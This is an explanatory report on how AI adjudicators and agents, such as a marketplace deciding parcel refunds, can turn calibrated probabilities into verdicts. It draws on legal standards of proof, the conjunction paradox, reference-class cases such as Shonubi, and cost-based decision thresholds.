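# How AI Decision Systems Should Turn Calibrated Probabilities into Verdicts

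## Why a probability is not yet a verdict

A standard of proof is a rule that sets how strong the evidence for a disputed claim must be before a decision-maker treats the claim as true. Courts need such rules because they have to decide cases in which nobody can be sure what happened. Ross writes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) that a court "cannot end its work with a 'maybe'", since the accused must either go to prison or go home. An AI system that rules on refund requests works under the same constraint, as does an AI agent that must either send a payment or hold it back. Such a system can often report an explicit probability, where a judge would usually report only a conclusion, but the probability does not settle the verdict by itself.

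### One claim at 0.7

Suppose a buyer tells an online marketplace that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The seller says it did arrive. From the tracking record and the messages, an AI model estimates a probability of 0.7 that the buyer's claim is true. The marketplace still has to decide whether to refund the money.

The marketplace first needs a threshold, the probability above which it treats a claim as established. The buyer gets the money if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.75. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The marketplace also needs a default, the outcome when the claim falls short, and a burden of proof, the rule that determines which party loses when that happens.

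The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the probability that a parcel never arrived is 0.7. If the buyer bears the burden, 0.7 is too low, and the seller keeps the money. If the seller must instead prove that the parcel arrived, the probability of arrival is only 0.3, so the seller fails and the buyer gets the refund. The verdict changes even though the evidence, the model and the threshold are the same. At a threshold of 0.75, the verdict depends on who bears the burden for every claim with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, while at 0.5 this happens only in an exact tie.

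A verdict also discards the probability behind it. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as a "binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1", with no room for a finding that something might have happened. A claim with a probability of 0.7 that clears the threshold therefore counts as true from then on, which causes problems only when another finding depends on it.

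*Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (Leggatt, 2023), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, describes a case in which rounding a probability too early would have done harm. A baby's oxygen supply had apparently stopped in hospital, and the trial judge had to decide whether someone had turned it off and, if so, who. For illustration, the lecture assumes a 55% probability that someone turned it off and, if someone did, a 60% probability that it was a student nurse's accident rather than a deliberate act by the mother. A judge who first rounded the 55% up to a certainty would have gone on to blame the nurse. But the probability that she turned it off was only 0.55 × 0.6, or 33%, so she probably didn't. Software can make the same mistake if it passes verdicts from one step to the next. It can avoid this by passing on probabilities and rounding once, at the end.

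### Calibration and its limit

All of this assumes that the 0.7 can be trusted. The usual test of whether to trust a source of probabilities is calibration. A source is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are true. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. One dry day doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated, because calibration is a property of a long run of estimates.

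Take 1,000 buyers who all say that a parcel never arrived, and a calibrated model that sorts their claims into four bands.

| Probability from the model | Claims | True | Untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 610 | 390 |

The marketplace can expect 610 of the claims to be true and knows roughly how many true claims are in each band, but not which ones they are. In the top band, 40 untrue claims have the same score as 360 true ones, so a rule that uses only the score must either treat all 400 alike or choose among them at random.

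Drawing lots produces more errors. Suppose the marketplace refunds a random 360 of the 400 claims in the band, so that the number of refunds matches the number of true claims. On average, 36 of those refunds go to untrue claims and 36 of the 40 refusals go to true ones, which makes 72 errors. Refunding all 400 would have produced 40.

The lowest expected number of errors for any rule based on these scores is 230, which comes from choosing the verdict that is right for most claims in each band (refund at 0.9 and 0.6, refuse at 0.3 and 0.1). Of those errors, 160 are false positives (untrue claims accepted) and 70 are false negatives (true claims rejected). Getting below 230 requires more information about the individual claims, for example from a photograph of the doorstep or a model that makes better use of the tracking data.

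Calibration alone is also weak evidence that a model is useful. A second model could give every one of the 1,000 claims a probability of 0.61. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 610 of the claims are true, but it would only be repeating the base rate, the share of true claims in the whole group, and could not distinguish one buyer's claim from another's. With a threshold of 0.5, the marketplace would refund everyone, including the 390 buyers whose claims are untrue. With a threshold of 0.75, it would refund no one, though 610 buyers are owed money. A model that gave 1 to every true claim and 0 to every untrue one would also be calibrated. Someone choosing between models therefore also has to check how well the scores separate true claims from untrue ones, which forecasters call resolution.

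### Three standards of proof

Courts have long had to choose thresholds. Burger (1979), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Addington v. Texas*, set out the American scheme in a case about a man whom Texas wanted to confine indefinitely in a mental hospital. He wrote that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". In an ordinary money dispute, the claimant needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, and the two sides share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so society bears almost all the risk. American courts use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, where more than money is at stake, as in deportation and some fraud cases. The Court chose this standard for confinement in a mental hospital.

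The middle standard is mainly American. According to the law-blog post *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008), Lord Carswell said in a House of Lords case that year that the common law recognises only the other two.

Leggatt explains the even split in civil cases. The claimant has a right to the money if their story is true, and the defendant has a right to keep it if not. The two rights carry equal weight, so the rule should not favor either side. At first sight, a parcel dispute looks much the same.

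Scholars have put numbers on all three standards. The third column below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), except for the lower figure for reasonable doubt, which Ross reports as a common estimate. The last column comes from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey conducted between 2007 and 2012 in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, expressed the standards as percentages.

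| Standard | Typical use | Threshold in the literature | Judges' mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Disputes about money | above 0.5 | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Deportation, some fraud cases, confinement in hospital | 0.75 to 0.8 | 73.4% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 0.9 to 0.95 | 90.1% |

The judges were a convenience sample, recruited at training conferences, but their average for reasonable doubt almost exactly matches the averages from surveys from around 1970 and 1982. Individual judges agreed less closely. The standard deviation was 7 percentage points, so a judge one deviation below the mean would convict at about 83%, tolerating more than five times as much doubt as a judge one deviation above it, who would convict at about 97%.

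The choice of standard matters a lot for the 1,000 parcel claims. A threshold of 0.5 leads to 700 refunds, one of 0.75 to 400, and one of 0.95 to none, although 610 of the claims are true. At 0.9, 400 people get a refund if a claim need only reach the threshold, but nobody does if a claim must exceed it, and a judge would not normally specify which rule applies.

### Why courts mostly refuse to name a number

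Courts mostly decline to adopt any of these figures. According to LexPlug's brief on *McCullough v. State*, a Nevada trial judge tried to explain reasonable doubt to prospective jurors on a scale from zero to ten. The state's supreme court held that this was reversible error, writing in its 1983 decision that the concept is "inherently qualitative" and that a number might lower the prosecution's burden. English judges have objected even in civil cases. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, Toulson (2013) reviewed a finding about what started a fire at a recycling centre. Counsel proposed giving each possible cause a percentage and checking whether any passed 50. Toulson rejected the method as "intrinsically unsound" because a past event either happened or did not.

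That argument fails as it stands, because a past event can still have a probability for someone who does not know the outcome. Leggatt gives the example of two coins that have been tossed and hidden. Anyone who has not looked can properly say that the probability of two heads is 25%. Leggatt still prefers judges to avoid percentages, because they have no way to measure whether testimony supports 55% rather than 60%, and the figure lends false precision to a hunch. This is a stronger objection, but it has much less force against a model with a record of calibration. When such a model assigns 0.9, about nine in ten claims with that score have turned out true, so the figure is a measurement, at least of the group.

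*Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 2004 American appeal that shows what goes wrong without such a record. A robbery victim had rated her certainty about a suspect at "seven or eight" out of ten, and there was no other evidence against him. Two of the three appeal judges threw out the finding of guilt, partly because an older survey showed that trial judges set the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt above 70 or 80 percent. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". He had a point in this case, because the majority compared a witness's rating of her own certainty with a threshold for the probability of guilt, although nobody knew how often witnesses who say "seven or eight" are right.

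Leaving the number out also causes problems. The review *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990) compared experiments in which people received the three standards of proof as probabilities, as legal definitions in words, or as both. When the instructions included a probability, stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff, as intended. Standards defined only in words did not have this effect. Newman, a judge, complains in *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* (2019) that trial courts often fail to make the criminal standard clear enough to juries.

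Ross notes that the vagueness can be defended because it lets a judge or jury fit the standard to the case. Software that compares a score with a cut-off lacks this flexibility. Its cut-off is a specific number whether or not anyone has discussed it, and a designer who follows the courts in declining to state one only hides the choice in the code.

### Adjudicators and agents

The legal standards developed for an adjudicator, a person or system that issues a binding decision between parties. An AI agent may instead act for one person. Suppose an assistant with access to a woman's accounts puts the probability that she wants a subscription cancelled at 0.7. She bears the loss whether the assistant cancels wrongly or wrongly does nothing. No opposing litigant shares the risk of error, so the threshold can follow her own view of which mistake is worse, and nobody else has grounds to object.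 She may accept 0.6 for cancelling a subscription but require 0.99 before the assistant sells her car.

A buyer and a seller each have grounds to demand that the marketplace announce its threshold in advance and apply the same one to the next dispute. They also need an answer, whereas the assistant can often ask the woman what she wants or choose a step it can undo.

Courts sometimes blur the two roles. One American jury instruction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, explains proof beyond reasonable doubt as proof on which a reasonable person would act without hesitation "in the most important of his own affairs". This may help convey how confident a juror should feel, but it is a doubtful guide to the threshold, because people acting in their own affairs bear the consequences of their mistakes, while a juror's mistakes harm someone else. The same caution applies to an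 agent whose action affects a third party. An assistant that reports a seller for fraud on its user's behalf is partly in the adjudicator's position, so the user's preferences alone can no longer set the threshold.

### Legal probabilism and its critics

So far this report has treated a verdict as a probability plus some rules for using it. Legal probabilism takes the same view of proof, holding that to prove a claim is to justify a probability for it above some threshold. This gives the balance of probabilities a plain meaning and offers a way to make reasonable doubt less vague, but it is a minority position among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some critics hold that the party with the best explanation of the evidence should win, whatever the probabilities. Others require that the decision-maker know the claim to be true, or that the evidence be as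 complete as a conscientious investigation would have made it. The critics' best-known objection comes from the proof paradoxes, cases in which bare statistics push the probability over the threshold and a verdict still seems wrong. Ross separates the question of whether probabilism describes what courts now do from the question of whether anyone should build a system that way. The second matters more to the designer of an AI adjudicator. Probabilism implies that a well-calibrated score and a well-chosen threshold are all the proof a refund needs, but if its critics are right, a marketplace could have both, give a claim a score of 0.9, and still lack the grounds to rule for the buyer.

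## Settle what the probability is about

A score of 0.9 on a parcel claim may be the probability that the parcel never arrived, or the probability that the marketplace's staff would have refunded the buyer. It may cover everything the buyer has to establish or only one part of it. It is also based on the records of a group of earlier claims, which another designer might have chosen differently. Each of these choices can change a verdict even if the threshold stays the same, so a designer has to settle them before choosing the threshold.

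### A past fact or a predicted decision

*Problems with Probability*, by Casey and Niblett, uses one invented lawsuit to separate two kinds of prediction. Pattie, a cyclist, hurts herself swerving to avoid a speeding car and sues Delivery Inc. for a million dollars. A camera caught a blurred image of the licence plate, and recognition software gives an 80% probability that the car was Xavier's, who drives for Delivery, and 20% that it was Yvette's, who has no link to the company. The 80% is about a past fact, whether Xavier was driving.

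Now suppose everyone agrees that Xavier was driving. Delivery is liable only if he is its employee rather than an independent contractor, which Canadian courts decide by weighing factors such as how much control the company had over him and who owned the car. A model trained on earlier judgments gives an 80% probability that a court would call him an employee. This means that courts would reach that conclusion in about eighty of a hundred such cases. The other twenty might reflect differences between judges, or details that the model ignores. Casey and Niblett hold that there is no correct answer for this second probability to be about.

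For the fact, they defend the balance of probabilities, because it keeps errors down. Their argument is the one against drawing lots among the parcel claims, with an urn of 80 black balls and 20 white ones in place of the parcels. Someone who guesses black for every unseen ball gets 80 right. Guessing black 80 times and white 20 times gets an expected 64 and 4 right, or 68 in total. (The article gives the total as 72, which is a slip in the addition.)

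A 50% cut-off has a different effect when the probability is a prediction of what a court would decide. Courts would have classified 80 of 100 workers like Xavier as employees, but the cut-off classifies all 100 that way, so a claim with an 80% chance of success becomes certain to succeed. This also affects settlements, which resolve most civil disputes before trial. If both sides put Pattie's chance of winning $1 million at 80%, they should settle for around $800,000. Once the cut-off guarantees her victory, the settlement moves towards the full $1 million, while a claimant with a 20% chance, whose case used to be worth about $200,000, gets nothing. The effect is largest near 50%. Claims with a 49% and a 51% chance now settle for similar amounts, close to $500,000, but under the cut-off the first would be worth nothing and the second $1 million. Casey and Niblett expect litigants to fight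 over which model the court should use, since two reasonable models can put the same case on opposite sides of 50%.

The settlement argument proves less than Casey and Niblett take from it. If both sides could run the licence-plate software before trial, and knew that the court would follow it, they would settle an 80% claim for close to the full sum in that case as well. But there the cut-off reduces mistakes about who was driving, whereas in employment cases it reduces disagreements with what courts would have done (20 in a hundred, against 32 for a lottery that matched the courts' frequencies). The value of reducing those disagreements depends on why the courts disagreed. If twenty cases went the other way because some judges are harder on companies, treating all hundred alike looks like an improvement. But the cut-off gets those twenty wrong if the courts were responding to facts missing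 from the model's data, and nobody can tell from the 80% figure which explanation is right. Casey and Niblett discuss several alternatives, such as leaving all but the clearest cases to human judges, but they don't find a clean one either.

A marketplace can start predicting what its staff will decide instead of whether a parcel is missing, without noticing the change. It seldom learns whether a parcel arrived, but it has many records of staff decisions, which makes them the easiest data to train on. Suppose staff refunded 90 of every 100 claims for cheap items because investigating cost more than the item, but only 60 of the 100 parcels were missing. A model trained on those decisions gives such a claim a probability of 0.9. That is calibrated as a forecast of what staff will do, but 0.3 too high as an estimate of whether the parcel is missing. If the threshold for a refund is 0.75, the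 marketplace will refund the claim even though the probability that the parcel is missing is only 0.6.

If the scores for the 1,000 parcel claims are forecasts of staff decisions, the 230 errors at a threshold of 0.5 become departures from past practice. Of these buyers, 160 would get a refund that staff would have refused, and 70 would be denied one that staff would have given. Nobody can say how many of these are mistakes without finding out what happened to the parcels.

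### One element or the whole claim

Legal claims usually have several elements, all of which must be true for the claimant to win. Suppose the marketplace refunds a buyer only if the parcel never reached them and they had not asked the courier to leave it outside. The model gives each element a probability of 0.7, so each clears a threshold of 0.5. But if the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the claim as a whole falls below the threshold.

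| What happened | Probability | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel missing, no request to leave it outside | 0.49 | Refund |
| Parcel missing, buyer asked for it to be left outside | 0.21 | No refund |
| Parcel arrived, no request to leave it outside | 0.21 | No refund |
| Parcel arrived, buyer asked for it to be left outside | 0.09 | No refund |

This is the conjunction paradox, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out in 1977 as an objection to treating proof as probability. It gets worse as elements are added, and three independent elements at 0.6 each have a joint probability of only 0.216. A seller who disputes a second point also makes the first one harder to prove, because two equally strong, independent elements must each reach about 0.71 before the whole claim reaches 0.5.

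Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, argue that the paradox needs two rules at once: the claimant wins by proving each element, and the claimant must prove the whole claim. Probability theory doesn't require the first rule. If proving each element is necessary but not sufficient, a buyer whose whole claim has a probability of 0.49 loses, and there is no contradiction. Schwartz and Sober find that the jury instructions in most American jurisdictions can be read this way, although some courts use verdict forms that leave unclear whether proving each element is enough.

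Schwartz and Sober also think that scholars have exaggerated the problem by assuming independence. In general, the probability that two elements are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If the second rises to 0.8 once the first is established, the whole claim has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and the buyer wins. They expect the elements of a lawsuit to support each other like this, but the elements of a refund claim may make each other less likely. Parcels left outside go missing more often, so a missing parcel makes it more likely that the buyer asked for it to be left there, and the true figure may be below 0.49. When two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, so a designer who has only checked the calibration of each element separately still doesn't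 know whether the whole claim passes.

### Replies that compare rival accounts

Other scholars change the meaning of proof to keep the principle that proving the parts proves the whole. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) proposes that, instead of applying a 0.5 threshold, a civil court should compare the claimant's story with the defendant's and rule for whichever is more probable. This comparison is equivalent to the 0.5 rule when the defendant's story is just that the claimant is wrong.

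Cheng does not let a defendant add up the probabilities of incompatible stories, such as "the parcel arrived, or if it didn't, you asked us to leave it outside", because he thinks a trial should end with some account of what happened. The court must therefore compare the buyer's 0.49 separately with each other row in the table. The ratios are 2.3, 2.3 and 5.4, so the buyer wins every comparison. When two stories differ on one independent element, the shared element cancels out and leaves 0.7 against 0.3. A claimant who is more likely than not to be right about each element therefore beats every rival story taken separately.

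But the seller is in the right if any of the other three rows is true, and those rows have a combined probability of 0.51. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, point out that ruling for the claimant in a hundred such cases would produce about 51 wrong verdicts and 49 right ones. The error rate is much higher with three elements at 0.6 each. Cheng's rule then favours the claimant, whose story has a probability of 0.216, because the best rival has only 0.144, but this verdict would be wrong about 78 times in a hundred.

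Allen and Stein's second objection fails. In their example, a claim has two elements, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The claimant loses on the second element, even though the claimant's full story, at 0.36, is six times as probable as a defence that denies both elements, at 0.06. But Cheng allows the defendant to concede the first element and deny only the second. That story has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, which is higher than the claimant's 0.36, so the defendant rightly wins.

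Another reply replaces probabilities with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Dawid, a statistician, that several independent testimonies give more support to a combined claim than any one of them gives to its own part. In the parcel case, if each element started at 0.5 and the evidence raised it to 0.7, the likelihood ratio for each is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.3. For the two together it is about 2.9, so the evidence does support the combination more strongly. But the combination started at 0.25, and a ratio of 2.9 raises it only to 0.49. The ratio measures how much the evidence changed the claim's probability, but a marketplace that wants to avoid wrong refunds needs to know the resulting probability. Urbaniak, another critic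 whom the encyclopedia cites, shows that the combined ratio can also fall below the ratios for the parts.

A simpler proposal is to assess the whole story at once on all the evidence, instead of element by element, perhaps with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the facts depend on one another with probabilities attached. This is the best way to catch dependence between elements. But if the elements really are independent, a sound assessment of the whole would also give 0.49, and the claim would still fail.

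Relative plausibility, a theory Ronald Allen developed with Michael Pardo, also judges whole stories, but without numbers. The fact-finder asks which side's explanation is more coherent, fits better with the causes of events and covers more of the evidence. In a civil case, the better explanation wins. Allen and Stein illustrate this with a traffic accident. A passer-by testifies that the defendant ran a red light, a doctor describes the injuries, and the claimant explains how the accident caused them. A court that assigned these points probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 would multiply them to get 0.45 and dismiss the case. Allen and Stein call that a bad mistake, because the claimant has an independent witness and a medical expert, while the defendant offers only his own word.

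Allen and Stein may well be right about courts, where the 0.8 is a guess and may not capture how much better one side's evidence is. Like the objection to percentages, their argument is much weaker against a calibrated model. The model's score already reflects the quality of the evidence, and ruling for the claimant whenever a whole story scores 0.45 would be wrong 55% of the time. Allen and Stein make this same complaint against Cheng, and they say the product should decide cases in which the evidence consists only of frequencies.

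Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two camps are compatible. He borrows a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr between the task a system performs and how it performs it. Sorting numbers, for example, is a task, and a particular sorting procedure is one way of doing it. Similarly, relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability theory supplies a method. Lazic relies on Cox's theorem, by which any numerical measure of plausibility that meets a few consistency conditions must behave like probability. Relative plausibility then becomes posterior odds, the probability of one explanation divided by that of the other, given all the evidence.

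This may reduce the dispute over vocabulary, but it does not resolve the paradox, as Lazic claims it does. He multiplies the odds for the two elements, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, gets 5.4 and concludes that the claimant is comfortably ahead. But that figure is 0.49/0.09, the probability that both elements are true divided by the probability that both are false. It omits the two mixed rows of the table, in which only one element is true. The claimant should lose in those cases too, and their combined probability is 0.42, so the odds for the claim are 0.49 to 0.51.

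A marketplace that writes its own rules can avoid most of this by applying its threshold to the whole claim and saying so. If it prefers Cheng's rule, perhaps because it wants a definite account of each dispute, it should know how many wrong refunds the rule will cause.

### An agent that must be right on every point

The case for multiplying is even clearer for an agent, since no legal tradition suggests that an agent should act because each part of its reasoning passed a test. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, study voice agents that carry out spoken commands. The agent acts correctly only if someone was speaking to it, the speaker had the authority to give the command, and it heard the words correctly. If each has a probability of 0.95 and the three are independent, the probability that the action is right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86.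 Given the losses that Latif and colleagues assume, this is just above the 0.85 needed for an action that is easy to reverse and well below the 0.97 needed for an irreversible one.

Independence matters less here than in the parcel dispute. However the three points depend on each other, the probability that all are true cannot exceed that of the least likely one, as Latif and colleagues note. If each point has a probability of 0.95, the joint probability also cannot fall below 0.85. The upper limit is more useful in practice. An agent that is 99% sure of the words but only 60% sure that anyone was talking to it has at most a 60% chance of doing the right thing.

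In their tests on recorded speech, a language model that decided for itself when to act carried out commands in 41.2% of recordings of side talk, speech that was not meant for it. Requiring high confidence in the transcript reduced this only to 36.5%. The agent was treating the probability that the transcript was correct as the probability that it should act, but a perfectly transcribed sentence may still be addressed to someone else. Systems that also considered whether the speech was directed at the agent acted on between 7.4% and 9.8% of the side talk.

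### The group behind the number

Even when a probability is about the right fact and covers the whole claim, it depends on a reference class, the group of cases whose frequencies produced it. A case belongs to many groups, whose frequencies can differ. A common rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but two equally narrow classes can give different probabilities.

Such a disagreement can occur within the top band of the parcel example, where 360 of the 400 claims are true. Suppose that 100 of the claims are for parcels sent to lockers, and that 70 of those are true, compared with 290 of the other 300. The score of 0.9 is calibrated for the band as a whole, but the frequency of true claims is 0.7 for lockers and about 0.97 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.75, the marketplace refunds a buyer who used a locker if it goes by the frequency for the whole band, but refuses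 the refund if it goes by the frequency for lockers. Narrowing the group further soon stops helping. If three of the eight locker claims from the buyer's own street are true, the frequency is 0.375, but eight claims are too few for a reliable estimate.

American courts dealt with this problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, who landed at New York's JFK airport from Nigeria in December 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in 103 balloons in his digestive tract. A jury convicted him for that trip, but federal sentencing rules also counted related drugs that a judge found he had smuggled before. Judge Jack Weinstein found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. The sentencing range for the last trip alone would have been 78 to 97 months before any other adjustment.

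An appeal court rejected the multiplication and asked for "specific evidence" of the earlier quantities. At the new hearing, the government produced records of 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at JFK with swallowed heroin over the same period. Its expert had a computer pick seven of their loads at random, add them up and repeat this 100,000 times. He estimated a 99% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,090 grams in total on his earlier trips. The defence expert objected that couriers might carry more as they gained experience and be easier to catch when they carried more, so the records might overstate a beginner's load. Nobody could test this because the data did not include how many trips each courier had made. Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and, after adding a penalty for perjury, imposed 151 months again.

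Newman (1997) wrote the decision in *United States v. Shonubi* that overturned this sentence too. He held that the court had asked for evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and the records showed only what 117 other people had done. Weinstein had pointed out that even the 427.4 grams was an extrapolation, since a chemist had weighed the contents of only four of the 103 balloons. Newman replied that the defence had not objected to that estimate and that those balloons were at least Shonubi's own. When the case returned to the district court, again as *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein obeyed the order and welcomed the shorter sentence, but called the appeal court's reasoning "of dubious validity".

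Newman's rule avoids the choice of reference class by not using one for the earlier trips, but a system that runs on scores has to use one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to make the choice less arbitrary. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson asked why a court should group Shonubi with heroin couriers when he was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge. Franklin answers that the class should be defined by every feature that correlates with the outcome in the data, which keeps the smuggling route and discards the toll-collecting job. Treating the choice as one between statistical models leads to similar advice, which is to avoid a class so broad that it misses real differences or so narrow that it picks up noise. Neither method settles whether a feature is fair to use. Dahlman considers this too, since a class based on nationality or neighbourhood may predict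 well and still burden honest people for what others in their group have done.

No formula makes the choice automatic, so a designer should at least make it visible by recording:

- which past cases produced the score, how many there were and over what dates
- how those cases got into the data (Shonubi's comparison group contained only couriers who had been caught, and a marketplace may know the truth only about claims it chose to investigate)
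- what counted as a true claim, and who checked
- which features define the group, which ones the designer left out, and why
- what probability the same case would get from other defensible groups

The last entry shows when the choice of comparison group matters. Statisticians who later reanalysed Shonubi's case found that his total exceeded 1,000 grams even on the reading of the data most favourable to him, but the conclusion that it exceeded 3,000 depended on a few unusually large loads. A court could therefore have relied on the first figure, but not the second, without settling every argument about the comparison group. The locker claims have a probability of 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in another, so with a threshold of 0.75, the choice of group decides who gets the money. The marketplace should make that choice before it knows which buyers will gain.

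## Set the threshold from the costs of error

Once a marketplace knows what probability each score represents, it can calculate a threshold from two quantities: the cost of refunding an untrue claim and the cost of refusing a true one. The calculation is simple, but deciding what counts as a cost and who may choose the figures is harder. A threshold that suits current claims may also change which claims people submit later.

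### The rule and its derivation

Let p be the probability that a buyer's claim is true. Refunding is a mistake only if the claim is untrue, which has a probability of 1 − p. If C(FP) is the cost of a false positive, the expected cost of refunding, meaning the average over many such claims, is (1 − p) × C(FP). Refusing is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is p × C(FN), where C(FN) is the cost of a false negative. The marketplace does better to refund when

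(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN)

Adding p × C(FP) to both sides gives C(FP) < p × [C(FP) + C(FN)]. Dividing by the sum of the two costs leaves the threshold:

p > C(FP) / [C(FP) + C(FN)]

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.2, so the marketplace should refund many claims that are probably untrue.

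John Kaplan made this argument for trials in 1968. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general version for machine learning, which is to list the cost of every prediction under every possible truth and choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on Kaplan's article, mentions the objection that a juror should aim at the truth rather than the best consequences. But a juror who is unsure can at most try to be right as often as possible. That amounts to treating wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad and convicting whenever the probability of guilt is above 0.5, which few people would accept in a criminal trial.

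The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Doubling both leaves every decision unchanged, according to the slides for LMU Munich's *Advanced Machine Learning*, so nobody has to estimate the absolute cost of a wrong verdict, only how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

With a small change, the formula can also include the value of correct verdicts. Let a be how much better it is to refuse than to refund when the claim is untrue, and b how much better it is to refund than to refuse when the claim is true. The threshold is a / (a + b). Suppose either mistake costs £60, the price of the parcel, and a correct refund also brings in £30 of later trade. Then a is 60, b is 90, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

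Elkan warns against economically incoherent cost tables, and counting one loss twice is an easy way to produce one. Suppose only the two £60 mistakes matter, but the marketplace enters £60 as the seller's loss from a wrong refund and another £60 as the seller's gain from a correct refusal. Then a doubles to 120 while b stays at 60, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 although the dispute has not changed.

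The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. In a lending example from the LMU slides, approving a bad borrower costs three times as much as turning away a good one, so the threshold for approval should be 0.75. For one widely used type of model, however, the threshold with the lowest measured cost was substantially different. Possible reasons include an unsuitable model and too little data. The lecturers' remedy is to try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest cost, and scikit-learn, a standard software library, includes a tool for this. The method works for a lender, who eventually learns who repaid, but a marketplace that seldom learns whether a parcel arrived has little data for tuning. A tuned threshold also no longer shows how its designer weighed the two mistakes. Where possible, it is better to correct the probabilities first and apply the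 costs afterwards. Elkan also recommends computing decisions from the model's probability estimates in a separate step, which lets the marketplace change the costs it assigns to errors without retraining the model.

### Three thresholds for the parcel claims

The table applies thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 to the 1,000 parcel claims. Each ratio lists the cost of a false positive first, and the less costly mistake counts as 1 in the totals.

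| Threshold | Refunds | False positives | False negatives | Total cost at 1:1 | Total cost at 3:1 | Total cost at 1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 900 | 300 | 10 | 310 | 910 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 160 | 70 | 230 | 550 | 440 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 40 | 250 | 290 | 370 | 1,040 |

Under each ratio, the threshold derived from it leads to the least harm of the three. If refusing a true claim is four times as bad as refunding an untrue one, a threshold of 0.75 leads to about three times as much harm as a threshold of 0.2.

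The marketplace doesn't need an exact ratio, though. Because no claim scores between 0.6 and 0.9, someone who puts the ratio at 2:1 (a threshold of 0.67) and someone who puts it at 8:1 (0.89) would reach the same verdict on all 1,000 claims. Real scores are less neatly separated, but these two people would still disagree only about claims that score between 0.67 and 0.89.

At exactly 9:1, the threshold is 0.9, which is also the probability of every claim in the top band. Refunding that band costs 9 × 40 for the untrue claims plus 250 for the true claims in the lower bands, or 610. Refusing every claim also costs 610, so the total cost is the same whether a claim must reach the threshold or exceed it.

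### Blackstone's ratio

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone famously wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91, which is close to the usual estimates of the probability required for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

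The saying can also be read as a target for the ratio of mistakes, with ten false acquittals for every false conviction. No threshold guarantees a particular ratio. At a threshold of 0.75, the marketplace weighs false positives three times as heavily as false negatives, yet it makes 250 false negatives and 40 false positives, a ratio of more than six to one. At 0.5, it weighs them equally but makes more than twice as many false positives as false negatives.

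The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the numbers of false positives and false negatives depend on how the claims are distributed. Suppose another marketplace has 900 claims at 0.8 and 100 at 0.1. The same threshold of 0.75 produces 180 false positives and 10 false negatives, reversing the earlier imbalance. On average, that threshold should still keep the share of refunds that are wrong to at most a quarter. In the parcel example, the share is a tenth because every refunded claim scores 0.9.

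Aiming directly for a set ratio of errors can lead to strange decisions. To make ten wrong refusals for every wrong refund, the marketplace would have to refuse about 79 of the 400 claims in its top band, chosen at random. That would prevent about 8 wrong refunds and add about 71 wrong refusals. At a cost ratio of 3:1, preventing 8 wrong refunds justifies at most 24 wrong refusals.

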